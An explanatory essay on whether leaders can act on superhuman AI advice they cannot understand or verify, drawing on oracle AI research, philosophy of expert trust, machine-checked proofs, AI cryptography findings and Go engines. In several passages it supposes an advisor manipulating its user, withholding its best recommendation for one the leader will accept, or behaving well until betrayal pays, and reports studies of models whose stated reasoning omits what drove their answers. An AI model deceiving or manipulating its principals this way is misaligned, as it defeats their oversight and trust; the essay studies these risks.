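# Acting on superhuman advice that cannot be understood or verified

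## The question and the notions it rests on

An advice-only AI answers questions and makes recommendations but takes no action of its own. Researchers usually call such a system an oracle. A superhuman advisor is an oracle whose recommendations in some field are better than those of the best humans in it. Someone else has to carry out what it recommends, so its effect on the world depends on how that person treats advice they may be unable to judge. The subject draws on AI safety research, the psychology of advice-taking and the history of leaders who refused good advice.

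Suppose a prime minister has had a superhuman advisor for four years. It has made recommendations on about three hundred matters, and officials who reviewed them found that they were better than the cabinet's own preference nearly every time. A hostile neighbour now has ninety thousand troops on the border. The advisor recommends that the prime minister withdraw both of the country's armoured brigades from the frontier within thirty-six hours and announce the withdrawal on television. The chief of the defence staff, the foreign minister and the head of intelligence seldom agree, but they all think this would invite an invasion. When the prime minister asks for reasons, the advisor produces forty pages on the neighbour's officer corps, grain contracts and succession politics, and says that they leave out most of the basis for its recommendation. The general staff can find no error in the pages,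 but cannot see how the recommendation follows from them.

The prime minister has received opaque advice, meaning advice whose real grounds the recipient cannot follow, even if it comes with an explanation. The staff cannot verify it either, because no test they could run before the deadline would establish that it is right without relying on trust in the advisor. The prime minister is left to weigh the advisor's record against the unanimous judgement of the experts.

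### Oracles and the power of their owners

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that acts on the world only by answering questions. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later compared oracles with other designs. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a genie as an AI that carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign as one that acts autonomously and may pursue long-range objectives. Oracles appeal partly because of safety, since they can influence the world only through their users (*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, 2017). *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and colleagues as a prominent example of an oracle. This system would generate theories to explain data and use them to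 answer questions, without being an agent. An oracle can still do harm if its aims differ from its user's, because it can try to manipulate the user, and isolating it offers little protection against that.

According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom also held that these designs have the same ultimate capability, since each can more or less emulate the others. But an oracle emulates a genie by telling its user what to do, so the emulation works only to the extent that the user complies.

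Forecasts of what AI will do for its owners often leave out this condition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagines a data centre equivalent to 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on intelligence. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In an earlier essay, from January 2026, Amodei treated strategic advice as a source of power in its own right. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay lists a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategist, among four technologies that autocracies could use for oppression, alongside autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance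 and personalised propaganda.

Much of this power would not depend on anyone taking advice. A drone that AI systems designed and built flies just as well for a general who distrusts AI. Strategic power does depend on it, and Bismarck is an apt name for the difficulty because the historical chancellor held office at the pleasure of his monarch. In 1890 a young emperor who no longer wanted his guidance forced him out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues more generally in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes less from brilliant scheming than from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate. A superhuman advisor has no authority of its own, so whatever strategic power it confers depends on its owner's willingness to act on its advice.

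Some writers doubt that people will be willing to act on such advice. In *6 potential misconceptions about AI intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, expects people to ignore some of the high-level advice that good AI strategists offer, much as they ignore prediction markets and economists. Gooen's evidence is informal but fair. Forecasting methods that do much better than most intellectuals already exist, and most people ignore them. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI cannot overcome closed minds and that decision-makers will still have to "act, or not act, on what they are told".

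### Hill and Blair's dilemma

The most direct statements of the problem come from the military. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, a report from the US Army War College, asked whether a commander should trust a war plan too complex for humans to understand, like a traveller blindly following GPS, or reject it and lose a strategy that might be superhuman. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that commanders will either act on recommendations they do not fully understand or intuitively trust, or reject them and risk defeat by an adversary who uses AI. Andrew Hill holds a chair at the same college, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command.

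Their example comes from the American Civil War. In 1863 the Union campaign against Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, had stalled. Ulysses S. Grant decided to leave his supply lines, march his army between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear, with no protected line of retreat across the river. Military doctrine at the time called for secure supply, a safe base and concentrated force. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of Grant's generals, thought the plan was reckless and a trap that an "enemy would be glad to manoeuvre a year" to get Grant into. Sherman followed his orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

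The case fits the AI dilemma only in part. Grant was in command, so the plan went ahead despite Sherman's disbelief. A superhuman advisor is more like a staff officer who can only recommend, and if Grant had been such an officer under Sherman, the plan would probably never have been carried out. Sherman also understood the plan well enough to say exactly what was wrong with it, so it was counterintuitive but hardly opaque. He knew Grant and, as Hill and Blair remark, trusted him. The example is also more persuasive because we know the plan worked. Many other commanders have marched away from their supplies and lost their armies, and a sceptic like Sherman would have been right about them.

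Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to have what they call strategic acuity, because it can find patterns too faint for human analysts and can learn by playing against itself, free of human precedent. They claim that the more creative and less obvious a strategic judgement is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand immediately. A system that learns through self-play develops rules of thumb that improve its performance, and nothing in the process favours rules a human could follow. They add that explanations will not close this gap in time. An AI can generate a plausible account that bears little resemblance to the computation behind its recommendation, as a parent explains presents with a story about Santa Claus. Nobody in the middle of a battle has time to find out whether the account is true.

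The argument depends mostly on the link between creativity and incomprehensibility, which Hill and Blair support mainly with games, where strong human players at first found some of the machines' best play baffling. The link cannot hold everywhere, since a mathematical proof or an engineering trick may be very hard to find but quick to grasp once someone shows it. Hill and Blair allow for exceptions by speaking of *immediate* comprehensibility, as a staff might work out in a month what it cannot see overnight. Their claim is most plausible for advice with a deadline, on questions that no short chain of reasoning can answer, which include many decisions in war and diplomacy. They propose a cross-check among several independently built AIs, which would give commanders grounds for trust but would not make the advice easier to understand.

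### The advisor's edge and the realised edge

How much a leader loses by ignoring good advice depends on which advice the leader ignores. Two quantities make this exact. The advisor's edge is how much better things would go if the leader followed the advice in full than if the leader decided alone. The realised edge is the part of it that remains after the leader has ignored, delayed or altered some of the advice. Let option *i* gain D_i over the leader's own choice, and let f_i be the probability that the leader follows it. If the recommendations are independent of one another, then

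advisor's edge = sum of D_i

realised edge = sum of f_i × D_i

Suppose a leader receives ten recommendations. Eight are unsurprising, such as a good civil servant might have proposed, and are worth 1 point each. The other two are counterintuitive and worth 20 points each. The leader follows 90% of the unsurprising advice and 20% of the counterintuitive advice.

| Advice | Number | Gain from each | Total gain | Share followed | Gain kept |
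|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsurprising | 8 | 1 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Counterintuitive | 2 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 8.0 |
| All | 10 | | 48 | 76% | 15.2 |

This leader follows 76% of the advice but gets about 32% of its value. An auditor who measured only adherence, the share of recommendations that the leader carries out, would conclude that the government listens to its advisor. Following all eight of the unsurprising recommendations, instead of 90% of them, would add only 0.8 points, whereas following half of the counterintuitive ones would add 12.

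The leader follows 76% of the advice but keeps only 32% of the edge because the leader tends to disbelieve the advice that is worth most. The share of the edge that survives equals average adherence plus a correction, which is the covariance of f and D divided by the average gain. In the example, the average gain is 4.8 points and the covariance is about −2.13, so the correction is −0.44 and the surviving share is 0.76 − 0.44 = 0.32. If the leader were equally likely to disbelieve valuable and trivial advice, the correction would be zero and 76% of the edge would survive.

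An advisor that expects to be disbelieved may also change what it recommends. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment in which a chess player receives suggestions from a far stronger machine without knowing whether it is trying to help the player win or lose. They observe that even a friendly oracle may have to suggest moves that look strong to the player as well as being strong. Suppose a leader will follow a counterintuitive option worth 20 one time in five, giving it an expected value of 4, and a conventional option worth 5 nine times in ten, giving it an expected value of 4.5. An advisor built to produce the best results would recommend the conventional option, and the leader would probably accept it. The leader would never hear of the better option, and the loss would not appear in any record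 of refused advice.

The example assumes that the advisor is always right, and real advisors are not. If the advisor adds an eleventh recommendation, a counterintuitive one that would lose 20 points if followed, full obedience yields 28 points. A leader who could pick out that single mistake and follow everything else would still get 48, more than the advisor's edge itself. Refusal loses points only when the advice is good. Whether leaders can tell good opaque advice from bad is an empirical question, and Miller and colleagues describe a set-up that could help answer it. The player commits to a move before hearing the oracle, and afterwards may choose only between that move and the oracle's suggestions, so an observer can see exactly when the advice changed the decision.

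Brenner would question how large the D_i are. He argues that political forecasting will stay less accurate than weather forecasting, because governments react to one another's moves and the future is contingent, and that more powerful AI will not remove this limit. If he is right, strategic advice can improve less than Amodei's comparison with marines and swordsmen implies, and the advisor's edge would be smaller. How much of that edge a leader would keep is a separate question.

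### The erosion argument

The view that distrust would waste most of a superhuman advisor's value rests on four premises:

1. The most valuable advice is opaque: most of the advisor's edge lies in recommendations whose real grounds the leader cannot follow.
2. Leaders discount opaque advice, refusing it, postponing it or watering it down more often than advice they understand.
3. This discounting destroys most of the value of the advice.
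4. Nothing offsets the loss.

If all of them hold, a government that owns a superhuman advisor keeps only a small share of the advantage it could have had. But even a third of an enormous advantage may be enough to overwhelm a rival that has no such advisor, so Amodei's forecast could still hold if much of the advantage is lost.

Each premise is open to doubt, and the following sections test them against evidence. Hill and Blair's case for opacity relies on games. Experiments on whether people trust algorithms give mixed support to the intuitive premise that leaders discount advice they cannot follow. The loss from refusing separate recommendations is proportional to the number refused, but dropping one step from a plan whose parts depend on one another may lose far more or far less than that step's share of the benefit.

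The claim that nothing offsets the loss is the most open to doubt. A leader might come to trust the advisor as its successes accumulate, or might follow it for fear of a rival who does. Trust could be slow to develop. In the example, two in every ten recommendations are counterintuitive and the leader follows one in five of those, so on average it takes twenty-five recommendations for the leader to follow one counterintuitive recommendation and see how it turns out.

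Leaders may also err in the opposite direction. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) thinks that leaders may be too arrogant, and too uncertain of the outcomes, ever to hand strategy over to AI completely, and may take guidance from it while making most choices themselves. He also cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people leave their judgement to the model when thinking is tiring and uncertain. A leader who did this would get the full benefit of a good advisor but also the full harm of a bad one's mistakes. NDU Press (2018) published a fictional story of how that might end, in which the United States and China rely on AI systems in a crisis that leads to a limited nuclear exchange and kills millions. Afterwards both governments try in secret to reconstruct how the systems reached their decisions. The developers explain that their military and business customers had left them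 no time to keep the programs needed for this up to date.

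## Understanding advice, checking it and trusting its source

Someone who accepts advice may understand why it is right, may have verified that it is right, or may have good grounds to trust whoever gave it. Any one of these can occur without the other two, but people often confuse them. For example, a minister may ask for an explanation and be satisfied once the officials sound as if they know their subject.

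In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can verify this by multiplying the two numbers, even if they heard it from a known liar and don't know how Cole found the factors. A patient who takes a tablet on the word of a doctor who has treated the family for twenty years has grounds for trust, usually without knowing any pharmacology or being able to test the prescription. Understanding without verification or trust is less familiar. Suppose a stranger tells an intelligence analyst that an enemy column will halt at a river because its bridging equipment has gone to another front. If the story is true, the analyst understands why the column will halt, but cannot confirm where the equipment is and has no reason to believe the stranger.

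### Proofs checked by machine

Mathematics has the clearest cases of verification without understanding. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step against fixed logical rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it. Anthropic's AI-generated Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take about 450 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes an attempt to compile the proof that ran out of memory and a later one that succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

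Somebody still has to understand what the theorem states. The Xena blog gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of a false statement could compile, so this mistake would be noticed. A statement that is true but differs from the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will compile. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

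Mathematicians who use these tools give the same warning. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) explains that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks. A notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of machine-checked research, says that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper finds that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof can still be sound, but it does not show that the written proof is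 correct.

When advice is easy to check, even a source that is usually wrong can be useful. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents propose large numbers of attacks on published encryption schemes. They never treated the agents' output as evidence and accepted only attacks that passed exact tests. Almost all of the proposed attacks failed, but the rest broke eight published constructions. One of these was a signature scheme's hash function, which is supposed to give different messages different fingerprints. The agents found two readable messages with the same fingerprint, which anyone can confirm by running the function on both.

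### How officials handled an AI's results on encryption

In late 2026 governments had to respond to a discovery of this kind. A large quantum computer, if anyone built one, would break most public-key encryption in use today, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" replacements. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For efficiency, they use lattices with extra algebraic structure. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

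The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, responded on the day of publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so a speed-up for very large n does little against them. The panel estimated that attacking even the weakest versions would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations, far more than the best attacks already known require.

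Lean confirmed that the proofs follow from the formal statements. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers, and no independent mathematician had yet gone through the proofs. The panel assessed what the results meant for systems in use, with help from AI models in optimising the attack and estimating its cost. Its reliance on AI models matters little here, because the attack would still be hopeless if the estimate were too high by a factor of a trillion trillion.

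The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes built on different mathematics. It also asked for more standards with diverse designs. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organisations to speed up the transition. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was.

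Within about two weeks of receiving the results, experts could say what they meant for users, although no human had fully checked the mathematics. Conditions were unusually good because the claim was precise, a machine could check the proofs, and governments had already chosen the recommended course. Continuing the transition would have been sensible even if the formal statements had turned out to be slightly wrong, and nobody had to do something that looked foolish just because a machine recommended it.

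Outsiders know much less about a second set of discoveries, made public the same week. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. Three US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), while the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately. The government has not said which algorithms are affected. Soghoian (2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*) understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy, and fears a rushed and expensive migration.

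Outsiders can neither understand nor verify these findings, but they have some reason to trust them. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, which suggests that the companies believe their own warning.

### Why strategic advice is the hard case

The prime minister deciding whether to withdraw two brigades has no formal statement for Lean to check. The decision will happen only once, and nobody will see what would have happened under the other choice. If the brigades leave and the neighbour doesn't invade, it may never have meant to, and if it does invade, it might have done so even if they had stayed, and destroyed them as well.

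The outcome is therefore weak evidence about the advice. Suppose the prime minister thinks the advisor and the generals are equally likely to be right, and that a withdrawal leaves a 10% chance of invasion if the advisor is right and a 60% chance if the generals are. Peace after a withdrawal is then 90% likely in the first case and 40% likely in the second, so observing peace should raise the prime minister's confidence in the advisor from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. The country would have taken an enormous risk, and there would still be a 31% chance that the advice had been bad.

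Feedback can also take decades, whereas a game shows within hours whether an engine's strangest move worked. After Bismarck's dismissal in 1890, Germany let its secret treaty with Russia lapse. Russia allied itself with France within four years, and the two fought Germany together in 1914. An official who wanted to judge that decision by its results would have waited 24 years, and historians still argue about how much the lapse contributed to the outcome.

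Adversaries make the problem harder because they react. The neighbour will watch the prime minister's broadcast and revise its plans. If it learns that the government follows an AI advisor, it can plant false grain contracts for the advisor to find. The advisor's good record against an opponent who did not know about it may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform against one who does.

Hill and Blair draw their model of trust from field artillery. Crews fire only if independently calculated firing data agree, then correct their aim by watching where the first rounds land. Strategists could also compare independent calculations, but they could not correct their decisions by trial and error, because a government cannot repeatedly withdraw its army from a frontier to test the advice.

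### Relying on experts one cannot check

If leaders can neither understand nor verify such advice, they have to rely on trust, and philosophers have studied when that is rational. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think an expert does. Deferring is often more rational than thinking for oneself, since the layperson's own inquiry would usually be worse. Hardwig noted that scientists depend on one another in the same way, and described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have said how some of its figures were obtained. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that this dependence rests on the expert's character as well as competence, because someone who cannot check the work cannot rely on a brilliant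 but dishonest colleague.

In Hardwig's examples, the chain of trust always ends with people who have the evidence and understand it. With a superhuman advisor, it would end with a machine, and no human specialist could tell the leader whether the machine was right.

Linda Zagzebski took deference further in the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Zagzebski argued that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's judgement should replace my own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. The idea comes from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces the subject's own view of what to do.

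A calculation shows why deferring to the advisor is attractive. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the advisor is right 95% of the time and the leader 70%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the advisor will be right in 89% of those disagreements. A leader who always defers is right 95% of the time, while one who overrides the advisor in a random quarter of disagreements is right only about 89% of the time. An override improves the leader's chances only if some warning sign is more than eight times as common when the advisor is wrong as when it is right. The leader's own alarm, the obvious candidate, is unlikely to be that good a sign if the most valuable advice is counterintuitive, because alarm will then often accompany the best advice as well as the worst.

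Critics of Zagzebski, including Jennifer Lackey, reply that people who set aside all their own reasons cannot notice when an authority says something outrageous. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh what they say with our other evidence. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies this debate to AI and sides with the critics. Lange accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but thinks uncritical deference to them is especially risky because they are opaque and give few outward signs of failing. Lange therefore thinks users should add an AI system's output to their other evidence rather than let it replace that evidence.

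Others disagree about whether a machine can be an authority at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and that a human and an AI system can form an expert together only if the human has properly mastered the system. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) defends accounts of authority that do not require the authority to hold beliefs or to intend to communicate them. This dispute matters less to a leader than it may seem. Sailors relied on barometers without believing that barometers understood anything, but they did need to know that one which worked in the North Sea would also work in the tropics. A leader likewise needs to know that an advisor which has been reliable in some conditions will be reliable in others.

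### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and their track records. Most of these become weaker when the expert is a superhuman advisor.

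Goldman thought that a novice who cannot follow a technical argument may still notice which side answers objections and which evades them. But a superhuman advisor could probably out-argue the general staff whether or not it was right about the brigades. The prime minister would learn more by asking an equally capable system to attack the recommendation, though someone would still have to judge the exchange.

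Agreement among experts counts as evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. AI systems trained on similar text with similar methods may resemble those followers. If two advisors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If a shared flaw causes half of each advisor's errors and the rest are independent, both will be wrong on just over 5%. Shared errors therefore limit what the cross-checks proposed by Hill and Blair can achieve.

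Third parties assess human experts mostly through degrees, licences and the opinion of colleagues, and would assess an AI advisor through test scores and audits. But examiners can mark only questions whose answers they know or will learn. They could establish that the advisor matches the best humans on those questions, but part of its advantage is on questions whose answers no examiner knows.

A human adviser may want promotion or own shares in an arms company. The AI has no career to protect, but the company that built it has customers and a home government. Training may also have given the AI aims that nobody intended, and these would be much harder to discover than a shareholding.

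Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who knows no astronomy cannot judge the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether it happens on the day. Enough correct predictions give the novice good reason to trust the astronomer's other predictions.

### What a clean record proves

A run of successes proves less than most people expect. Suppose that the advisor fails on each recommendation with probability p, and that failures are accidental and independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

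(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical statisticians call it the rule of three and use it to judge how safe a treatment is when no patient in a trial has been harmed.

| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
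| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 30 successes, a failure rate of 10% is still possible, since an advisor with that rate would succeed 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. The true rate is probably lower. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after 30 successes would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But for a decision that could ruin the country, the highest plausible rate matters too. Suppose that following the advice gains 100 points if it is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong. The leader then needs to be more than 91% confident that the advice is right, which 30 successes do not guarantee.

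The prime minister's record of three hundred recommendations looks much better. If none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. But the rule assumes that the next recommendation is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which were probably mostly routine. Suppose that a fifth of them were counterintuitive and that the government followed one in five of these, as in the example of the leader who kept only a third of the advisor's edge. Only twelve counterintuitive recommendations would then have been tested, and twelve successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. If none of the twelve concerned a threatened invasion, the record contains no direct evidence about such cases.

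An advisor's record on small decisions may also be a poor guide to its advice on large ones. Wars and financial collapses are rare, so the advisor has had fewer examples to learn from. An adversary will put far more effort into deceiving a government about an invasion than about a fishing quota. Officials can usually see within a year or two whether advice on hospital waiting lists worked, so the record consists mostly of advice that was easy to judge. And if the advisor is deliberately behaving well until a decision is important enough to make betrayal worthwhile, no number of small successes will reveal it.

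The record is still useful, because general ability carries over to some extent. Someone who has given excellent advice on three hundred varied matters is more likely to give good advice on the next one than someone who has not. But how far that ability carries over to a rare and dangerous case cannot be calculated from the record alone and requires a judgement about the advisor and the case.

### Whether explanations help

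Leaders who distrust a record usually ask for reasons. Experiments support Hill and Blair's warning that an AI's reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people and had learned to do arithmetic separately, so its explanation did not have to match its method.

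In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are now well out of date, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. But the experiments establish that a fluent and sensible account of a decision can leave out what produced it.

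Even an accurate explanation may not help people decide when to rely on the advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent, both of which gave them something to check. An earlier review by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly argued that explanations improve decisions made jointly with an AI only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Anyone can trace a route drawn through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit, but a list of the factors an AI considered when recommending a surgeon or a war plan doesn't let people verify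 the recommendation.

People may also respond to whether they like the reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed each person three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. When choosing which advisor to consult, participants most often picked the one that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of the decision those values favoured. It received 40% of the choices, about 8 percentage points more than an advisor that argued from the same values and recommended the decision they favoured. The preference weakened when Park and colleagues asked about using the same advisors for new tasks. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about which to consult, but in 38% of choices about which to let act on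 their behalf.

The experiment suggests that people may be more willing to listen to an unwelcome conclusion if the reasons for it are congenial. It does not show that participants would have followed the advice, because they were choosing whom to consult and some may just have wanted to hear the other side. A superhuman advisor that knew its leader's values could give congenial reasons for almost anything, which might make the leader more likely to follow its advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

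The forty pages on the neighbour's officer corps and grain contracts would be more useful if they included forecasts that the staff could check before the deadline. Suppose the advisor predicts that the neighbour will cancel a particular grain contract by the next morning, and that a cancellation is 80% likely if the advisor's analysis is right and 10% likely if it is wrong. A cancellation would then raise the prime minister's confidence in the analysis from 50% to 89%. That is a bigger rise than peace after the withdrawal would justify, and it would come before the brigades had moved. The staff would still have to work out whether withdrawing the brigades was the right response, even if the advisor had read the neighbour correctly.

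## How players received the moves of superhuman game engines

People have more years of experience with machines that outplay every human in board games than in any other field. Hill and Blair used board games as evidence that the best advice can baffle experts. Board games are also a good place to see how experts respond to such advice.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade. Go players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo pressed on one of Lee's stones from the fifth line from the edge. Players had long avoided this kind of move so early in a game because it lets the opponent secure territory nearer the edge.

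Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* reports that one commentator double-checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier and was now advising its developers. The move puzzled him too at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the new stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He became one of the move's best-known admirers.

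AlphaGo had learned to predict human play from millions of moves in human games, and it estimated that a person would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times. It played the move anyway because its training against itself and its search of possible continuations favoured it. People sometimes find such moves too. Lee's only win of the match came in the fourth game, after he played move 78, which Google also put at about 1 in 10,000.

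AlphaGo won the second game, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis later called move 37 the critical move that helped it win. The win alone does not show that the move was critical, since AlphaGo was the stronger player and might have won with an ordinary move. Some contributors to *What was so great about Move 37*, an online forum discussion, think the move's fame is exaggerated. One points out that Lee once made good use of a "broken ladder", a pattern associated with beginners.

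In the fourth game, AlphaGo replied badly to Lee's move 78 and then made several moves that the commentators correctly saw as blunders. Hassabis said that the program had gone wrong at move 79 but that its estimate of its own chances did not reflect the mistake until about move 87. Someone who had learned from move 37 of the second game to trust AlphaGo whenever it looked foolish would have been wrong to trust it here.

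Nobody on AlphaGo's side had to decide whether to follow its advice. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur player, sat opposite Lee Sedol and placed each stone where the program indicated. If Huang had been free to choose, he might not have played move 37. Fan Hui might have played it, since he saw its point in ten seconds and each side had two hours to think.

### What Go players did next

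Professionals soon had much more evidence of how strong these programs were. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a newer version of AlphaGo called Master played 60 online games against professionals and won them all. By the rule of three, 60 straight wins put its chance of losing such a game below about 5%, at 95% confidence. The prime minister in the earlier example tested only 12 counterintuitive recommendations in four years, and would need 20 years to test 60 at that rate.

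Players began to copy the machines. For instance, they invaded corners within the first few moves, which teachers had long discouraged. Free superhuman programs followed, so any professional could use one to analyze a position instead of guessing at the reasons for the moves in AlphaGo's published games.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move, and treated a smaller gap as a better decision. The quality of decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that departed from every earlier game in the data also became more common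 and more closely associated with good decisions.

A player who only memorised a program's favourite openings would also score well on this measure, but the programs beat humans so heavily that moving closer to their play is very likely an improvement even then. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes another study, which found that the gains were largest early in the game, where uncertainty is higher and players have more to learn from AI. Players at all levels improved, but younger ones adapted faster.

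Go professionals everywhere gained access to these programs at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the programs' effect from other changes. Chess offers a better comparison because chess computers were sold in Western countries from 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance* reports an analysis of more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games, which found that access to the computers made players improve faster. Those early machines were much weaker than the best humans, so they helped mainly as practice partners that were always available.

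Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so they study its ideas at home. There they can try every reply that worries them, and by the time they use an idea they usually understand something of why it works. The history of game engines therefore doesn't show people acting on advice they could not understand.

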